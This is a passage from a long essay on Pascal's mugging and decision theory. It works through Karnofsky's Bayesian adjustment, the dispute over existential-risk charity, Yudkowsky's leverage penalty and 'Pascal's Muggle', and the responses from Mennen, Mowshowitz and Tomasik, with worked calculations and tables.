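Karnofsky wrote that his analysis also extends to log-normal distributions, but the result depends on how the error grows with the estimate. If the logarithm of an estimate X has a constant error of 1, the adjusted value is about 1.28 × √X. A claim of a million units shrinks to about 1,300, but a claim of a googol is still worth more than 10⁵⁰, so a mugger can succeed by naming a larger number. If the error in the logarithm instead grows as fast as the logarithm, the adjusted value never exceeds about 2.25.

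If the prior has a heavier tail, the adjustment can almost disappear. Suppose the smallest possible effect is 1 and the chance of an effect of at least N is 1/N¹·⁵. With an error of 1, an estimate of 10 shrinks only to about 9.7, whereas the normal prior halves it, and an estimate of 100 shrinks by about 0.03. The prior still reduces a mugger's claim of X if the error is also X, because such an estimate favors X over zero by a factor of only about 1.65, which is less than one bit of evidence. As X grows, the adjusted value settles near the prior mean of 3. But if the tail falls no faster than 1/N, the prior has no finite mean, and the adjusted value keeps growing with the claim.

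In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, Russell (2022) applies the adjustment to probabilities instead of values. In his continuation of Bostrom's dialogue, half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance. Pascal's guess about which kind he is facing carries no information, so he should plan as if the chance were always about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. An offer that seems worth 1.5 times his wallet is then worth 0.75 times his wallet if he guessed the higher figure, and 7,500 times if he guessed the lower. When offers seem equally good in this way, he should refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less so. More realistic errors can justify larger discounts, but Russell finds that the discount is always finite, so Pascal should still accept a large enough offer.

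### The dispute over existential risk

Karnofsky's argument seemed to undermine the case for charities that try to reduce existential risks, which endanger humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Kaas (2013) replied in *Bayesian Adjustment Does Not Defeat Existential Risk Charity*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one such charity, funded the paper. Kaas argues that the adjustment defeats the case for these charities only if the prior nearly rules out large effects, and that nobody's experience justifies such a prior.

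Some large effects have already happened. Kaas quotes Carl Shulman's observation that vaccination in poor countries appears to save lives hundreds of times more cheaply than typical life-saving charity in rich ones. Under a normal prior, a result more than seven standard deviations above the median has a probability of one in hundreds of billions. In the comments on GiveWell's post, the philosopher Toby Ord accepted the general method but said that a log-normal distribution was wrong for Pascal's mugging and only approximate for health programmes. Some programmes do harm, and others save almost as much money as they cost, which makes their cost-effectiveness arbitrarily high.

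Kaas also doubts that people can extrapolate from their own lives to efforts on a global scale, since nobody has watched an effect last longer than a human lifetime. Karnofsky's broader evidence is that rough calculations could have predicted enormous value for many past actions, few of which succeeded. But if each action had only a 10% chance of success, ten failures in a row would have a probability of about 35%, so they would be only about 1.5 bits of evidence that such efforts never work.

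To show what a less extreme prior implies, Kaas supposes that the chance of a charity saving at least X lives per million dollars is (10/X)¹·⁵. The claim that international aid saves 1,000 lives per million dollars then has a prior of one in 1,000, and the claim that work on existential risk saves 100,000 has a prior of one in a million. The second claim is 1,000 times less probable but its payoff is 100 times larger, so it needs a likelihood ratio only ten times as strong to match the first in expected value. Kaas compares this with recognising an acquaintance in a foreign country, where a good look overcomes prior odds of billions to one against.

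Karnofsky replied that he had never claimed to refute the case for existential risk charity in general. He was objecting to charities that make no strong case for their effectiveness and argue that the stakes justify support however small the chance of success. He also said that his prior concerned how good an action is compared with other actions, not how many lives it might save. He would pay $100 for a 1/N chance of saving N lives, for any N, if the calculation were well supported. Such a chance saves one life in expectation, which is well within the range of ordinary good deeds.

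This makes the normal prior easier to defend, but it still constrains probabilities only indirectly. If the mugger's offer can't be a googol times better than a donation to a good charity, either his story is extraordinarily improbable or the donation also has some chance of affecting a comparable number of lives. Karnofsky leans towards the second answer for real charities, because helping people now has lasting effects that rough calculations leave out, but it is harder to see how a donation could have a comparable chance of affecting 3↑↑↑3 lives.

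Karnofsky also pointed out that evidence can overcome even a tiny prior, since people readily believe someone who says which whole number they drew at random between 1 and 10¹⁰⁰. That statement is very strong evidence, because a speaker who had drawn another number would hardly ever name this one by mistake. But liars often name enormous numbers, so a mugger's claim is weak evidence.

Both sides accepted that the shape of the prior's tail matters. Karnofsky's test was whether the probability of an impact of at least X falls faster than X rises. In Kaas's calculation it does, but ordinary evidence could still overcome the low prior for existential risk work.

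### The case for dogmatism

Philosophers call it "dogmatism" to be nearly certain that the mugger's story is false, however much he promises. The essay on the dogmatic solution to recklessness rejects Karnofsky's appeal to life experience, because a record of everyday decisions can't justify such confidence about sorcerers from another dimension. It favors assuming that the story is almost certainly false before considering any evidence.

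This could be called motivated reasoning, since the agent adopts a belief because it dislikes the consequences of doubting it. The author answers that Occam's razor is no better justified. Someone who treats every sequence of 100 coin tosses as equally likely must still give heads a one-half chance on the last toss after seeing 99 heads in a row. To learn anything, people must first assume that some patterns are more likely than others, and using past experience to justify that assumption would be circular.

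The analogy between dogmatism and Occam's razor is incomplete. Nobody could learn from experience without some assumption like Occam's razor, but people without dogmatism could still predict coins and muggers perfectly well, and would go wrong only in how they acted on remote possibilities. A commenter adds an objection to which the author has no good reply: usefulness does not favour Occam's razor in particular either, since a prior that made an exception for one favourite complicated hypothesis would also allow learning.

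In the discussion, the author also falls back on a different view of probability, based on Leonard Savage's derivation of probabilities from axioms about consistent choice. On this view, a probability describes how someone will act, not how strongly they believe something. Assigning the mugger's story a tiny probability then means refusing to act on it as a policy. This avoids the charge of believing something without evidence, but it also gives up the claim that the story is unlikely in any other sense.

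The author concedes that dogmatism does not prevent all recklessness, because it works only when the agent is free to choose the probabilities. If the agent somehow knew for certain that a gamble had a one-in-a-googol chance of saving 3↑↑↑3 lives, its prior would give it no reason to refuse.

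## Testing the penalty on a mugger who shows evidence

So far the mugger has offered only words, but in *Pascal's Muggle* Yudkowsky has him show evidence. A listener has just refused to pay five dollars to save a googolplex lives, because they put the chance of anyone having power over that many people at about one in a googolplex. The mugger's shabby clothes then turn into black robes in which tiny galaxies twinkle, and a gap edged with blue fire opens in the sky. Through it the listener sees the mugger's image at a keyboard, with a green button that would save the googolplex people. Screams from the next street suggest that everyone else can see the gap too.

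The listener, the original "Pascal's Muggle", still refuses. They are willing to believe that the man is a "Matrix Lord", someone who runs our world as a simulation, but not that five dollars would save a googolplex people. The mugger offers to rearrange the planets and wait for observatories to confirm it, or to let the listener play with the program that contains the people he would save. Neither would help, because the listener needs about 3.3 googol bits of evidence to reach even odds, and their eyes supply about a megabit a second.

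### How much evidence a person can receive

Yudkowsky thinks a century of experience could supply a likelihood ratio of 10^(10²⁶) "at the absurdly most". He assumes a megabit of sensory data per second, with at least a one-in-a-trillion chance of error in each bit. A bit that unreliable can favour one hypothesis over another by at most about a trillion to one. A century contains about 3.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, so his assumptions actually give a maximum ratio of about 10^(4 × 10¹⁶). Both figures are negligible compared with a googolplex, or 10^(10¹⁰⁰).

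The ceiling depends on the error rate as well as the number of bits. One commenter points out that probability theory lets an agent give the next bit a 1/3↑↑↑3 chance of being a zero, so a single zero could be overwhelming evidence. An agent could likewise consider a torn sky so improbable under every other hypothesis that one glimpse would prove the mugger honest. Another commenter replies that it would be crazy to be that certain about what one will see, because people hallucinate and light can fall into any pattern by chance. That reply seems right, because a likelihood ratio can never exceed one divided by the chance of seeing the same thing for some other reason.

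The same reasoning suggests that the limit on the strength of the evidence is much lower in practice. Yudkowsky's estimate assumes that each bit can go wrong independently, but a single psychosis could produce the robes, the screams and the observatories' reports together. If an agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of suffering a delusion that would show it all of this, no display can raise the odds that the mugger is telling the truth by much more than a factor of a billion, however long it lasts.

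The earlier story of simulated people with tags before their eyes does not help the mugger against a self-sampler. It looks like an exception because a listener who sees no tag can be almost certain of not being one of those people, and Yudkowsky admitted that he had not considered how a simply described world could produce such enormous likelihood ratios. But a self-sampler also treats the missing tag as evidence against the existence of that world.

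### A billion lives for five dollars

The leverage penalty does not recommend the Muggle's refusal. Yudkowsky writes that he realised only recently that an agent with this penalty might pay the mugger. The agent should still think the offer almost certainly false, but it has to multiply the new probability by the payoff.

Suppose the mugger offers 3↑↑↑3 lives and the agent's prior for the claim is 1/3↑↑↑3. That morning, the agent would have put the chance of seeing such a sky below one in a billion, but would have expected an honest Matrix Lord to be able to produce it. The display therefore raises the probability of the claim to at least 10⁹/3↑↑↑3. Multiplying by 3↑↑↑3 lives gives an expected payoff of at least a billion lives. Yudkowsky's listener says the probability is so small that "God couldn't find it with an electron microscope", but hands over the five dollars.

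For a prior of 1/N and a likelihood ratio of L, Bayes' theorem gives a posterior of L/(N + L − 1). The expected number of lives is therefore

N × L / (N + L − 1),

which is close to L whenever N is much larger than L. The table takes L to be a billion.

| Lives promised | Probability that the promise is true | Expected lives saved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 99.9% | 999,000 |
| 1 billion | 50% | 500 million |
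| 1 trillion | 0.1% | 999 million |
| A googol | 10⁻⁹¹ | 1 billion |
| 3↑↑↑3 | 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 | 1 billion |

The agent believes the mugger's promise only if it is small compared with the evidence. Once the promise is large, adding more lives doesn't make the agent pay more, so the mugger can raise the price only by showing better evidence. This agrees with the earlier limit of c/P(E) on the expected payoff, where c is one and P(E) is one in a billion.

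Yudkowsky's mugger asks for very little, but a mugger could demand far more. If the agent can save a life elsewhere for $5,000, a billion expected lives justify paying $5 trillion.

### The price of the mugger's bare word

The formula also determines how much the agent should pay when the evidence is weak. With a likelihood ratio of 1, it gives exactly one expected life, so the agent should pay up to $5,000 to a stranger who has told it nothing useful. The penny offer already showed this weakness.

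One commenter notices that the case is worse than that. In the penny offer, the agent gives the promise a probability of 1/N after hearing it, but 1/N was supposed to be the prior, and the mugger's words are also evidence. Suppose an honest Lord would certainly make this offer, and an ordinary stranger would make it one time in a million. Hearing the offer then makes the promise about a million times more probable. Under the leverage penalty alone, the agent now expects to save a million lives and should pay up to $5 billion, although it has seen no magic.

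The combined prior avoids this because its complexity penalty also lowers the probability of the Matrix Lord story. If that story takes 400 bits and c is one, the expected payoff is about 10⁻¹²⁰ × L lives.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Expected lives, leverage penalty alone | Expected lives, both penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 10⁻¹²⁰ |
| The mugger's bare word | 1 million | 1 million | 10⁻¹¹⁴ |
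| The opened sky | 1 billion | 1 billion | 10⁻¹¹¹ |

An agent with both penalties keeps its money when it hears the offer, and still does when the sky opens. Five dollars is worth a thousandth of a life at the assumed price, so the agent would pay only if the likelihood ratio reached about 10¹¹⁷, or 389 bits. Yudkowsky's figure of a billion lives uses the leverage penalty alone. He proposes combining the two penalties later in the same essay.

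### A Lord who lies

More evidence of the mugger's powers would raise the expected payoff, but only up to a point, because a lying Lord could put on the same display. Let q be the prior probability that the man is a Matrix Lord, and h the chance that such a Lord would keep his promise, before dividing by N for leverage. The prior for an honest Lord is then q × h/N. If any Lord would put on the display E, the expected number of lives after seeing it is

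(q × h/N) × N / P(E) = q × h / P(E).

But P(E) is at least q, since both honest and lying Lords produce E. The expected payoff therefore cannot exceed h lives, and h is at most one. As the evidence improves, the agent becomes sure it is dealing with a Lord, and the value of the offer rises towards h lives. If h is one in a thousand, the agent ends up willing to pay only five dollars.

One commenter suggests also paying after the sky opens because the man may be able to save a billion people even if he can't save 3↑↑↑3. Counting such exaggerators doesn't raise the limit. Any given Lord would actually save only one of the possible numbers of people, so the chances for all those numbers add up to at most one, and so do the expected lives.

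To get more money, the mugger needs evidence that an honest Lord would be more likely to provide than a lying one. If he has kept ten earlier promises, and a liar would have had an even chance of keeping each, his record favours honesty by about 1,000 to 1. The value of the offer could then rise to 1,000 × h lives. So what the agent pays still depends on evidence under the combined prior, but once the agent accepts that the man is a Lord, only evidence of his honesty matters.

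### Revising the prior after a shock

Yudkowsky distrusts his own calculation for a different reason. He calls it less stupid than the original Muggle's reasoning, because the agent at least responds to what it sees, but "overly clever". He is nervous about an agent that sees the sky split open and hands over five dollars while believing the money has only about a 10⁹/3↑↑↑3 probability of doing any good.

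Yudkowsky imagines that he would still pay, but would also conclude that he had been wrong to make the prior so low, and would listen carefully to whatever the mugger could tell him about estimating probabilities. Suppose someone gives a hypothesis odds of a quadrillion to one against and then sees evidence of a billion to one in its favour. Bayes' theorem leaves odds of a million to one against. Yudkowsky would instead suspect that the original odds were a mistake, or that the evidence was weaker than it seemed. People with well-calibrated priors should hardly ever see billion-to-one evidence for a hypothesis they had singled out beforehand as almost impossible.

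His mugger tries to exploit this. He argues that if the sky would persuade the listener, the listener must already give the story a probability of at least 10^(−10²⁶), since no evidence could overcome a lower one. Even that probability, multiplied by 3↑↑↑3, justifies paying at once. Yudkowsky refuses to pay. He admits that this is logically incoherent, but thinks incoherence is acceptable in a reasoner with limited computing power.

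Yudkowsky compares this to mathematics. Someone who accepts a set of axioms but has not worked out all their consequences might give a theorem X a 50% chance of being true. A friend then points out a lemma Y that looks true and clearly implies X. The person now gives X and Y together a 90% chance and raises X to 91%. Their probabilities have changed because they understand their axioms better, though they have observed nothing new about the world. Yudkowsky thinks a torn sky would similarly show him that he had miscalculated his prior. He insists that the mugger must actually tear the sky, because people learn nothing from being asked to imagine it.

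The mugger also asks whether anyone could make 3↑↑↑3 statements and expect to be wrong only about once. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody could, but denies that human fallibility is a reason to raise the probability of whatever hypothesis a stranger picks. Doing so for every hypothesis would make the probabilities add up to more than one.

The essay calls this revision "a tad underspecified", and when questioned, Yudkowsky conceded that it was very underspecified, like most of what anyone knew about reasoning with limited computation. A commenter notes that before the shock, the agent considers hallucination far more likely than a real miracle, and asks why it would not commit in advance to treating any future miracle as a hallucination.

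The difficulty is clearest when the mugger asks for more than five dollars. Suppose meeting his demand would kill ten billion people. With the leverage penalty alone, the agent calculates in advance that accepting an offer backed by a torn sky would save only a billion lives in expectation, so it wants its future self to refuse. If the future self revises its probability to one in a thousand, it will expect to save a googolplex divided by a thousand lives and will agree. An agent that foresees this has good reason to prevent the revision.

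Once the agent has revised its prior, N no longer cancels. An agent with linear utility will sacrifice almost anything for a larger promise, and if it drops the leverage penalty for every hypothesis, its expected-value sums will diverge again. The revision lets the agent come to believe in the stakes based on evidence, but removes its protection just when a powerful stranger is making demands.

### Mennen's side bet

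Alex Mennen argued in 2017 that the leverage penalty does not explain why people refuse the mugger, because nobody holds probabilities as low as 1/3↑↑↑3. To show this, he adds a side bet to the story. After providing overwhelming evidence, the mugger says that if he is telling the truth about the 3↑↑↑3 lives, some unlikely fact X is also true. The listener later gets a chance to bet on X with somebody else.

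Suppose X had a 1% chance of being true, and a ticket that costs a dollar pays $50 if X is true, so the ticket was worth 50 cents. If the listener now gives the mugger one chance in ten of being honest, the probability of X rises to 10.9% and the ticket is worth $5.45. If the listener gives him a chance of 10⁹/3↑↑↑3, the ticket is still worth 50 cents. Mennen expects most people would be confused and cautious, but would think they had learned something about X and would bet if the odds were good enough. The number of lives at stake offsets the tiny probability when the listener decides whether to pay the mugger, but the side bet's $50 payout is too small to do so.

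Defenders of the penalty can reply that the listener may have learned about X from a liar. Even the Muggle accepts that the man is a Matrix Lord, and someone who can tear open the sky might well know whether X is true and mention it while lying about the lives. The bet isolates the disputed probability only if a Lord lying about the lives would be no more likely to mention a true X than a false one. Mennen is probably still right about what people believe, but someone choosing a prior for an artificial agent could accept this argument about human psychology and keep the penalty.

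Mennen also asks what it could mean to give something a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3. It could mean that the agent would accept a bet at those odds, but the prize would have to be worth about 3↑↑↑3 times the stake, and whether anything can be worth that much is part of the dispute. At familiar stakes, an agent with a probability this low would act as if the hypothesis were false until it saw evidence favoring the hypothesis by about 3↑↑↑3 to one. Someone who would change their mind long before that, as Yudkowsky says he would, does not act as if they had the probability they claim.

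### Calibration and a floor on probabilities

Mennen's objection to revising only when shocked follows from the rules of probability. The probability of a hypothesis H must be at least the chance of seeing evidence E multiplied by the probability of H given E. Suppose an agent thinks it has one chance in a trillion of ever seeing the sky torn open, and knows that it would then give the mugger one chance in a thousand of telling the truth. Its present probability that the mugger is telling the truth must be at least 10⁻¹² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻¹⁵. If it assigns 1/3↑↑↑3 instead, the chance that it will ever be justified in raising that probability to 10⁻¹⁵ can be at most 10¹⁵/3↑↑↑3.

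He thinks the comparison with mathematics supports this conclusion. Hearing about the lemma is enough to change someone's view of the theorem, and imagining the torn sky should work the same way. Limited computing power might excuse people who have never considered the case, but Yudkowsky has described it in detail and said how he would respond, so he has already done the reasoning that was supposed to be too hard.

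This seems to be a sound objection to the revision, but not to the penalty itself. An agent that applies Bayes' theorem to its original prior is consistent, because it never expects to give the mugger one chance in a thousand. Someone can therefore keep the penalty and avoid the objection by giving up the revision, but must then accept that the agent will still disbelieve the mugger after seeing the sky torn open.

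Mennen prefers to set a minimum probability. Cromwell's rule, as statisticians call it, is the advice never to give probability zero to anything logically possible. His "strong Cromwell's rule" would also forbid giving any empirical hypothesis a probability below about 10^(−10²⁶), which matches Yudkowsky's upper limit on the strength of evidence. He argues that probabilities can still add up to one under this rule, because nobody can consider anywhere near 10^(10²⁶) mutually exclusive hypotheses in a lifetime.

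A floor on the probability lets the agent respond to evidence, but an agent with linear utility will still pay on the mugger's word alone. Even at the lowest permitted probability, an offer of a googolplex lives has an expected value of 10^(10¹⁰⁰ − 10²⁶) lives. Mennen accepts this result and attributes it to linear utility, a response that belongs with the remedies that change the agent's values.

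The floor also cannot apply to every hypothesis an agent might consider, since infinitely many probabilities at or above it would add up to infinity. If it covers only those the agent has considered, a mugger can raise the probability of a hypothesis just by mentioning it. Mennen admits a related mistake in his sequel, *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*. His earlier argument compared only a few salient outcomes, and he now thinks the answer depends too heavily on which outcomes one chooses. He concludes that the full sum does not converge under linear utility, so the agent cannot even conclude that paying is better.

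### Mowshowitz's reason to pay

Zvi Mowshowitz, who replied to both writers in 2017, also refuses the mugger at first and pays after the sky opens, but he does not attribute this change to the numbers. He calls the leverage penalty a "crude hack" and says that even before the sky opens, he thinks the probability that the man is a Matrix Lord is much higher than five in a googolplex.

His explanation is based on the incentives that paying creates. Someone who pays for extravagant stories encourages people to tell them. Muggers carry guns because people hand over their wallets when threatened with guns, and if people also did so when threatened with bananas, muggers would carry bananas. But tearing the sky costs more than five dollars, and anyone who could do it would have easier ways to get money, so the mugger has little reason to lie and paying him does not encourage imitators. Mowshowitz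 adds that the show alone would be worth more than five dollars.

Most people would probably recognise this as their own reason, and it explains why they would change their minds about paying even without a precise estimate of the lives at stake. But it isn't enough for an agent that maximises expected value with linear utility. Suppose that a policy of paying would attract a million liars, each of whom takes five dollars. At $5,000 a life, that money could have saved 1,000 lives. If the agent gives the mugger a 10⁻²⁰ chance of honestly offering a googolplex lives, the expected gain from paying is still vastly greater. A commenter makes this point to Mowshowitz, writing that without a leverage penalty, tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs outweigh every practical reason he gives.

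Mennen adds that such an agent would keep paying when the liars arrived, and would look desperately for more money when its own ran out, since any one of the muggers might be honest. He also doubts that many liars would come, because hardly anyone tries this trick in real life.

In reply, Mowshowitz accepts something close to the penalty. He says that before he meets any mugger, he has to regard honest ones who offer no evidence as an insignificant source of value, and that his probability for them "really is that low". Hearing the claim raises the probability a great deal, but he keeps to the policy he chose beforehand. He defends this inconsistency as a consequence of limited computing power, much as Yudkowsky does. He also suggests that people who receive such offers save no more than about one life each on average, and allows that careful use of Bayes' theorem often has much the same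 effect as a leverage penalty. His account of incentives gives a good reason not to reward stories, but it relies on something like the penalty to keep the payoff from outweighing that reason.

### What remains of the three requirements

The leverage penalty alone fails the refusal test, because the agent pays the mugger without evidence, and it does not make the expected-value sums converge. Adding the complexity penalty makes the agent refuse when there is no evidence and makes the sums converge. Seeing the sky torn open does not change either result. The agent may eventually pay a few dollars to a man who has proved that he is a Matrix Lord, but it will not pay more if he names a larger number.

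The penalty leaves the agent only partly responsive to evidence. The agent can come to believe almost anything about the mugger, including that he runs the world, and act on it, but it cannot receive enough evidence to believe that a googolplex lives depend on its five dollars. Even believing that a googol lives do is difficult, because the agent would need at least 332 bits of evidence that the Lord is honest rather than lying. Its eyes could receive that many bits in a fraction of a second, but the Lord controls what they see. If one lying Lord in a thousand would fake the same proof, the proof favours honesty by at most 1,000 to 1, or about 10 bits.

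Perhaps an agent should be this hard to persuade when it is dealing with someone who can fabricate its whole experience. The same stubbornness is harder to defend towards a physicist whose well-tested theory implies that a googolplex people could live in the future.

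## Testing the penalty on evidence that humanity's future is vast

Evidence of enormous stakes can come from astronomy as well as from a mugger. The galaxies our descendants could reach contain roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms and show no sign of other inhabitants. In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky supposes, very loosely, that a civilisation could turn those atoms into 10⁸⁰ centuries of life. About 10¹¹ humans have lived so far, none for much more than a century. If we destroy ourselves, the later lives will never happen, so a tiny early population appears to control the fate of nearly everyone who could ever live.

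The leverage penalty makes that position very improbable. The bound of 100/X was for ten decisive events with ten people responsible for each. Here 10¹¹ people share responsibility for each event, so the bound becomes 10¹¹ × 10/10⁸⁰, or 10⁻⁶⁸. Overcoming it takes about 226 bits of evidence, the amount of information in the results of 226 fair coin tosses.

The table shows how many bits of evidence bring such a position to even odds. The middle column is for a person who alone decides the fate of N others, with a prior of 1/N. The last column is for 10¹¹ people who decide it together, with a prior of 10¹²/N.

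| Lives at stake | One person decides | 10¹¹ people decide together |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁵⁰ | 166 bits | 126 bits |
| 10⁸⁰ | 266 bits | 226 bits |
| A googolplex | 3.3 googol bits | 3.3 googol bits, less 40 |

### Finding out that one is an early human

Yudkowsky thinks a person can get the 226 bits by looking around the room. If we take the evidence at face value, only 10¹¹ of the 10⁸⁰ life-centuries belong to creatures who find themselves in organic bodies on Earth before anyone has settled the galaxies. Early humans are sure to have such experiences and almost nobody else has them, so having them is overwhelming evidence of being an early human. To offset the penalty, one's experiences need only be at least as rare as one's leverage.

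The same evidence also offsets most of the penalty on a person's belief that their own role is unusually important. Suppose 10,000 people in all of history make a major contribution to a project that saves the galaxies. Being one of them is only 10⁷ times less probable than being an early human, so the belief requires about 23 more bits of evidence. Yudkowsky suggests that the experience of donating to such a project could provide them, unless many people hallucinate making donations.

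His calculation assumes that the universe contains 10⁸⁰ lives and leaves only his place among them uncertain. For someone who doubts that the future will be vast, the view from the room can be evidence against a vast future. Suppose humanity either dies out after 10¹¹ people or goes on to 10⁸⁰ lives. In the short history, everyone's experience resembles ours, while in the long history only one life in 10⁶⁹ does. An agent that reasons by self-sampling therefore multiplies the odds of the long history by 10⁻⁶⁹ when it looks around.

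This is the doomsday argument again, but with a penalty of 229 bits instead of the ten in the earlier example. It is hard to see what evidence could outweigh that. If one doomed civilisation in a billion would find equally convincing reasons to expect a long future, those reasons supply at most about 30 bits. Had the two histories started out equally probable, the self-sampler would now expect about 10⁻⁶⁹ × 10⁸⁰ = 10¹¹ lives to depend on humanity's survival, roughly one for each person who has lived. Survival still matters to this agent, but the size of the galaxies no longer affects how much.

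Self-indication would cancel the doomsday effect. In this case, Yudkowsky's own model would too, because it divides a universe's weight among its causal nodes instead of its people. The atoms of the distant galaxies exist whether or not anyone settles there, so if living matter does not contain vastly more nodes than dead matter, an early human gets about the same weight in both histories. Yudkowsky's reassurance therefore depends on our being random samples of physical events rather than of people.

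### A theory that allows a googolplex descendants

Yudkowsky continues the Muggle's story a few days after the sky closes. The Muggle works at a physics institute, where a colleague presents an explanation of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. Her equations are very simple and exactly fit petabytes of telescope data. The Muggle is delighted at first, but then works out that the equations would let our descendants compute with dark energy and create about a googolplex people. Since people now alive could prevent that by destroying themselves, the Muggle concludes that the equations must be wrong.

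The colleague wonders whether the effects of her own actions on that future might cancel out exactly, down to the googolth decimal place. The Muggle sees no way for that to happen. Because so few people are alive so early, anyone's share of influence should be at least one part in ten trillion. That share of a googolplex lives is 10^(googol − 13) lives, still far too many for the Muggle to believe in.

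If a theory makes it nearly certain that a googolplex lives depend on us, the theory can't be much more probable than our having that influence. The Muggle must therefore give the equations a probability of around one in a googolplex and use it for every purpose, including predicting next month's measurements, allocating telescope time and deciding what to teach. A rival theory might fit the data badly and need a million more bits to state, but that disadvantage is negligible beside the equations' penalty of 3.3 googol bits.

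The Muggle could keep most of the original theory's predictions by adding an exception to the equations that prevents large-scale computing with dark energy. If the exception takes 200 bits to state, an ordinary physicist would consider the amended theory about 10⁶⁰ times less probable than the original, while the Muggle would consider it almost infinitely more probable. Both theories predict the same telescope data, so the Muggle would still predict astronomical observations well. But even after watching a small dark-energy computer work, the Muggle would be certain that something must prevent anyone from computing this way on a large scale.

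A defender of the penalty can reply that it applies to our pivotal position, not to the physics. In Yudkowsky's model, a larger population reduces the weight of each place in a universe but not the weight of the universe itself. The equations would then have the prior probability that their simplicity warrants. But the physicists also know that they live early and have to take that into account. The result depends on which people or things the weight is divided among.

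Suppose people share it, and the equations leave a 10% chance that humanity dies out before it can use dark energy. If it does die out, the googolplex people never exist and early lives are typical. The penalty therefore lowers the probability of the equations by only a factor of about ten, or 3.3 bits, relative to a theory that guarantees a short history, and the telescope data can easily make that up. The physicists can accept the equations and use them throughout physics, but they must also be almost certain that humanity will die out before it can use dark energy, although nobody has found any particular danger. The expected number of lives that depend on avoiding extinction is then about 10¹², because the penalty cancels the googolplex, as it did with the mugger's promise.

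The reply fails if the weight is divided among causal nodes. The universe that the equations describe may contain a googolplex nodes whether or not anyone lives there. If it does, every early human in it gets about a googolplexth of its weight, even in histories where humanity dies out, and any theory with a much smaller universe becomes more probable. Counting nodes removed the doomsday effect for a future of 10⁸⁰ lives, but here it makes the agent reject the equations.

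With self-indication, the physicists could judge the equations by simplicity and fit alone and also believe in the large future. But they would then expect something close to a googolplex lives to depend on our survival, so the slightest effect on our chance of surviving would outweigh every other consideration, which is what the penalty was supposed to prevent.

### When others have the same experience

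The physicists have another reason to doubt their position. Suppose one in 10⁵⁰ of the googolplex descendants hallucinates being a physicist who has just explained dark energy. There would be 10^(googol − 50) such people and only a handful of real discoverers, so anyone who believed in that future and had the experience should conclude that they were almost certainly hallucinating. Yudkowsky accepts this reasoning for payoffs like 3↑↑↑3, but thinks 10⁸⁰ future lives are too few for chance hallucinations to outnumber the real early humans.

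Some copies of our experience might not arise by chance, however. Harris's *Summary: Simulation Expectation* explains an argument that Bostrom published in 2003. A future civilisation could run millions of simulations of slight variants of the 21st century. It would seem to the simulated people, as it does to us, that they really lived in the 21st century. If they greatly outnumber the people who really did, we are most likely simulated. Harris adds that the argument is only as strong as our belief that there are so many simulated people. Civilisations might nearly always die out before they could run such simulations, or might hardly ever choose to. Bostrom has defended a probability of about 20% that we are simulated, according to *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered*.

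Yudkowsky considers a case in which 10²⁰ simulated people look around a given room for every real person who does. Seeing the room then removes most of the improbability of being an early human, but leaves only a 10⁻²⁰ chance of being an original one. About 66 of the 229 bits are lost. Multiplying that chance by 10⁸⁰ lives still gives 10⁶⁰, so influence on the future remains enormous. He adds that the leverage penalty does not force anyone to believe in these simulations when the stakes are only 10⁸⁰. In an online comment, by contrast, he wrote that anyone who adopts the penalty will end up thinking they are probably in a simulation. A truly effective charity, he suggested, might then pay for better meals at decision theory conferences, since simulators might be especially interested in them.

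More observations won't provide the missing bits of evidence, because a perfect simulation produces the same observations as the original. Every observation therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1 between the two. *Why you do not need to worry about the standard argument that you are a Boltzmann brain* (2024) makes the general point that when the data are irrelevant to a hypothesis, only its prior matters.

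That paper also finds a contradiction in the usual argument that one is a brain assembled by chance. The argument starts from a theorem that if one assumes only that entropy, or disorder, is low now, it increases towards the past as well as the future. Our memories and records would then probably be accidents. But physicists rely on those records when they accept the laws of physics behind the theorem. The contradiction does not show that the hypothesis is false. It also gives no comparable reason to dismiss the hypothesis that we live in a simulation, because the builders could have put reliable records in it.

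### Tomasik's dampening argument

Brian Tomasik of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, argues in *How the Simulation Argument Dampens Future Fanaticism* (2016) that simulations also raise the value of helping people and animals soon. He is arguing against the view that effects on the far future matter something like 10³⁰ times more than effects on those now alive. He thinks that most simulations of our time would end early, partly because simulating a planet-sized computer would take at least another planet-sized computer. Efforts to shape the far future would therefore succeed only when made by the original, unsimulated people. Exact copies of a person make the same choices, so near-term help would do good in every copy's simulation that includes the beneficiaries and runs for a few decades.

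Let E be the amount of conscious life on Earth in the next century or two, and N the average amount that a civilisation's computers will support in the future. Let F be the fraction of all that future computation devoted to detailed simulations of planets on the verge of settling space. T is how much more a unit of future experience matters than a present one, for instance because it is more intense. D is a discount for how much harder it is to do reliable good in the far future. The value of far-future efforts divided by the value of near-term ones is then

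T × D / (E/N + F).

Tomasik gets the same ratio whether he treats himself as a random person among all those who seem to live at this time or as all his copies acting together. If there are no simulations, F is zero and the ratio grows in proportion to N. If F is positive, the ratio cannot exceed T × D/F, however large the future is, because a larger future also contains more copies of the present. He notes that this limit has an effect similar to the leverage penalty's, without anyone having to impose a penalty.

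He estimates D at 10⁻³, allowing a factor of ten for the difficulty of telling whether an action will help or harm the far future, and a factor of 100 because later generations may undo it. He sets T at 10⁴, assuming that 0.01% of future experience might be 10⁸ times as intense as ours. He sets F at 10⁻⁶, supposing that one part in 10,000 of future conscious computation goes to simulating ancestors and 1% of that to simulating the period just before space settlement. The table uses his T and D and takes E/N to be 10⁻³⁰.

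| Fraction of computation simulating times like ours (F) | Value of far-future efforts relative to near-term ones |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10³¹ |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 10²¹ |
| 10⁻⁶, Tomasik's estimate | 10⁷ |
| 1, the largest possible | 10 |

Tomasik estimates that the far future still matters ten million times more than the near term, even though the simulations reduce its advantage by a factor of 10²⁴. With his values of T and D, no value of F could reverse the ranking. Near-term help matters more only if T × D is smaller than F, so the dispute depends at least as much on how well anyone can steer the far future as on how many simulations there are.

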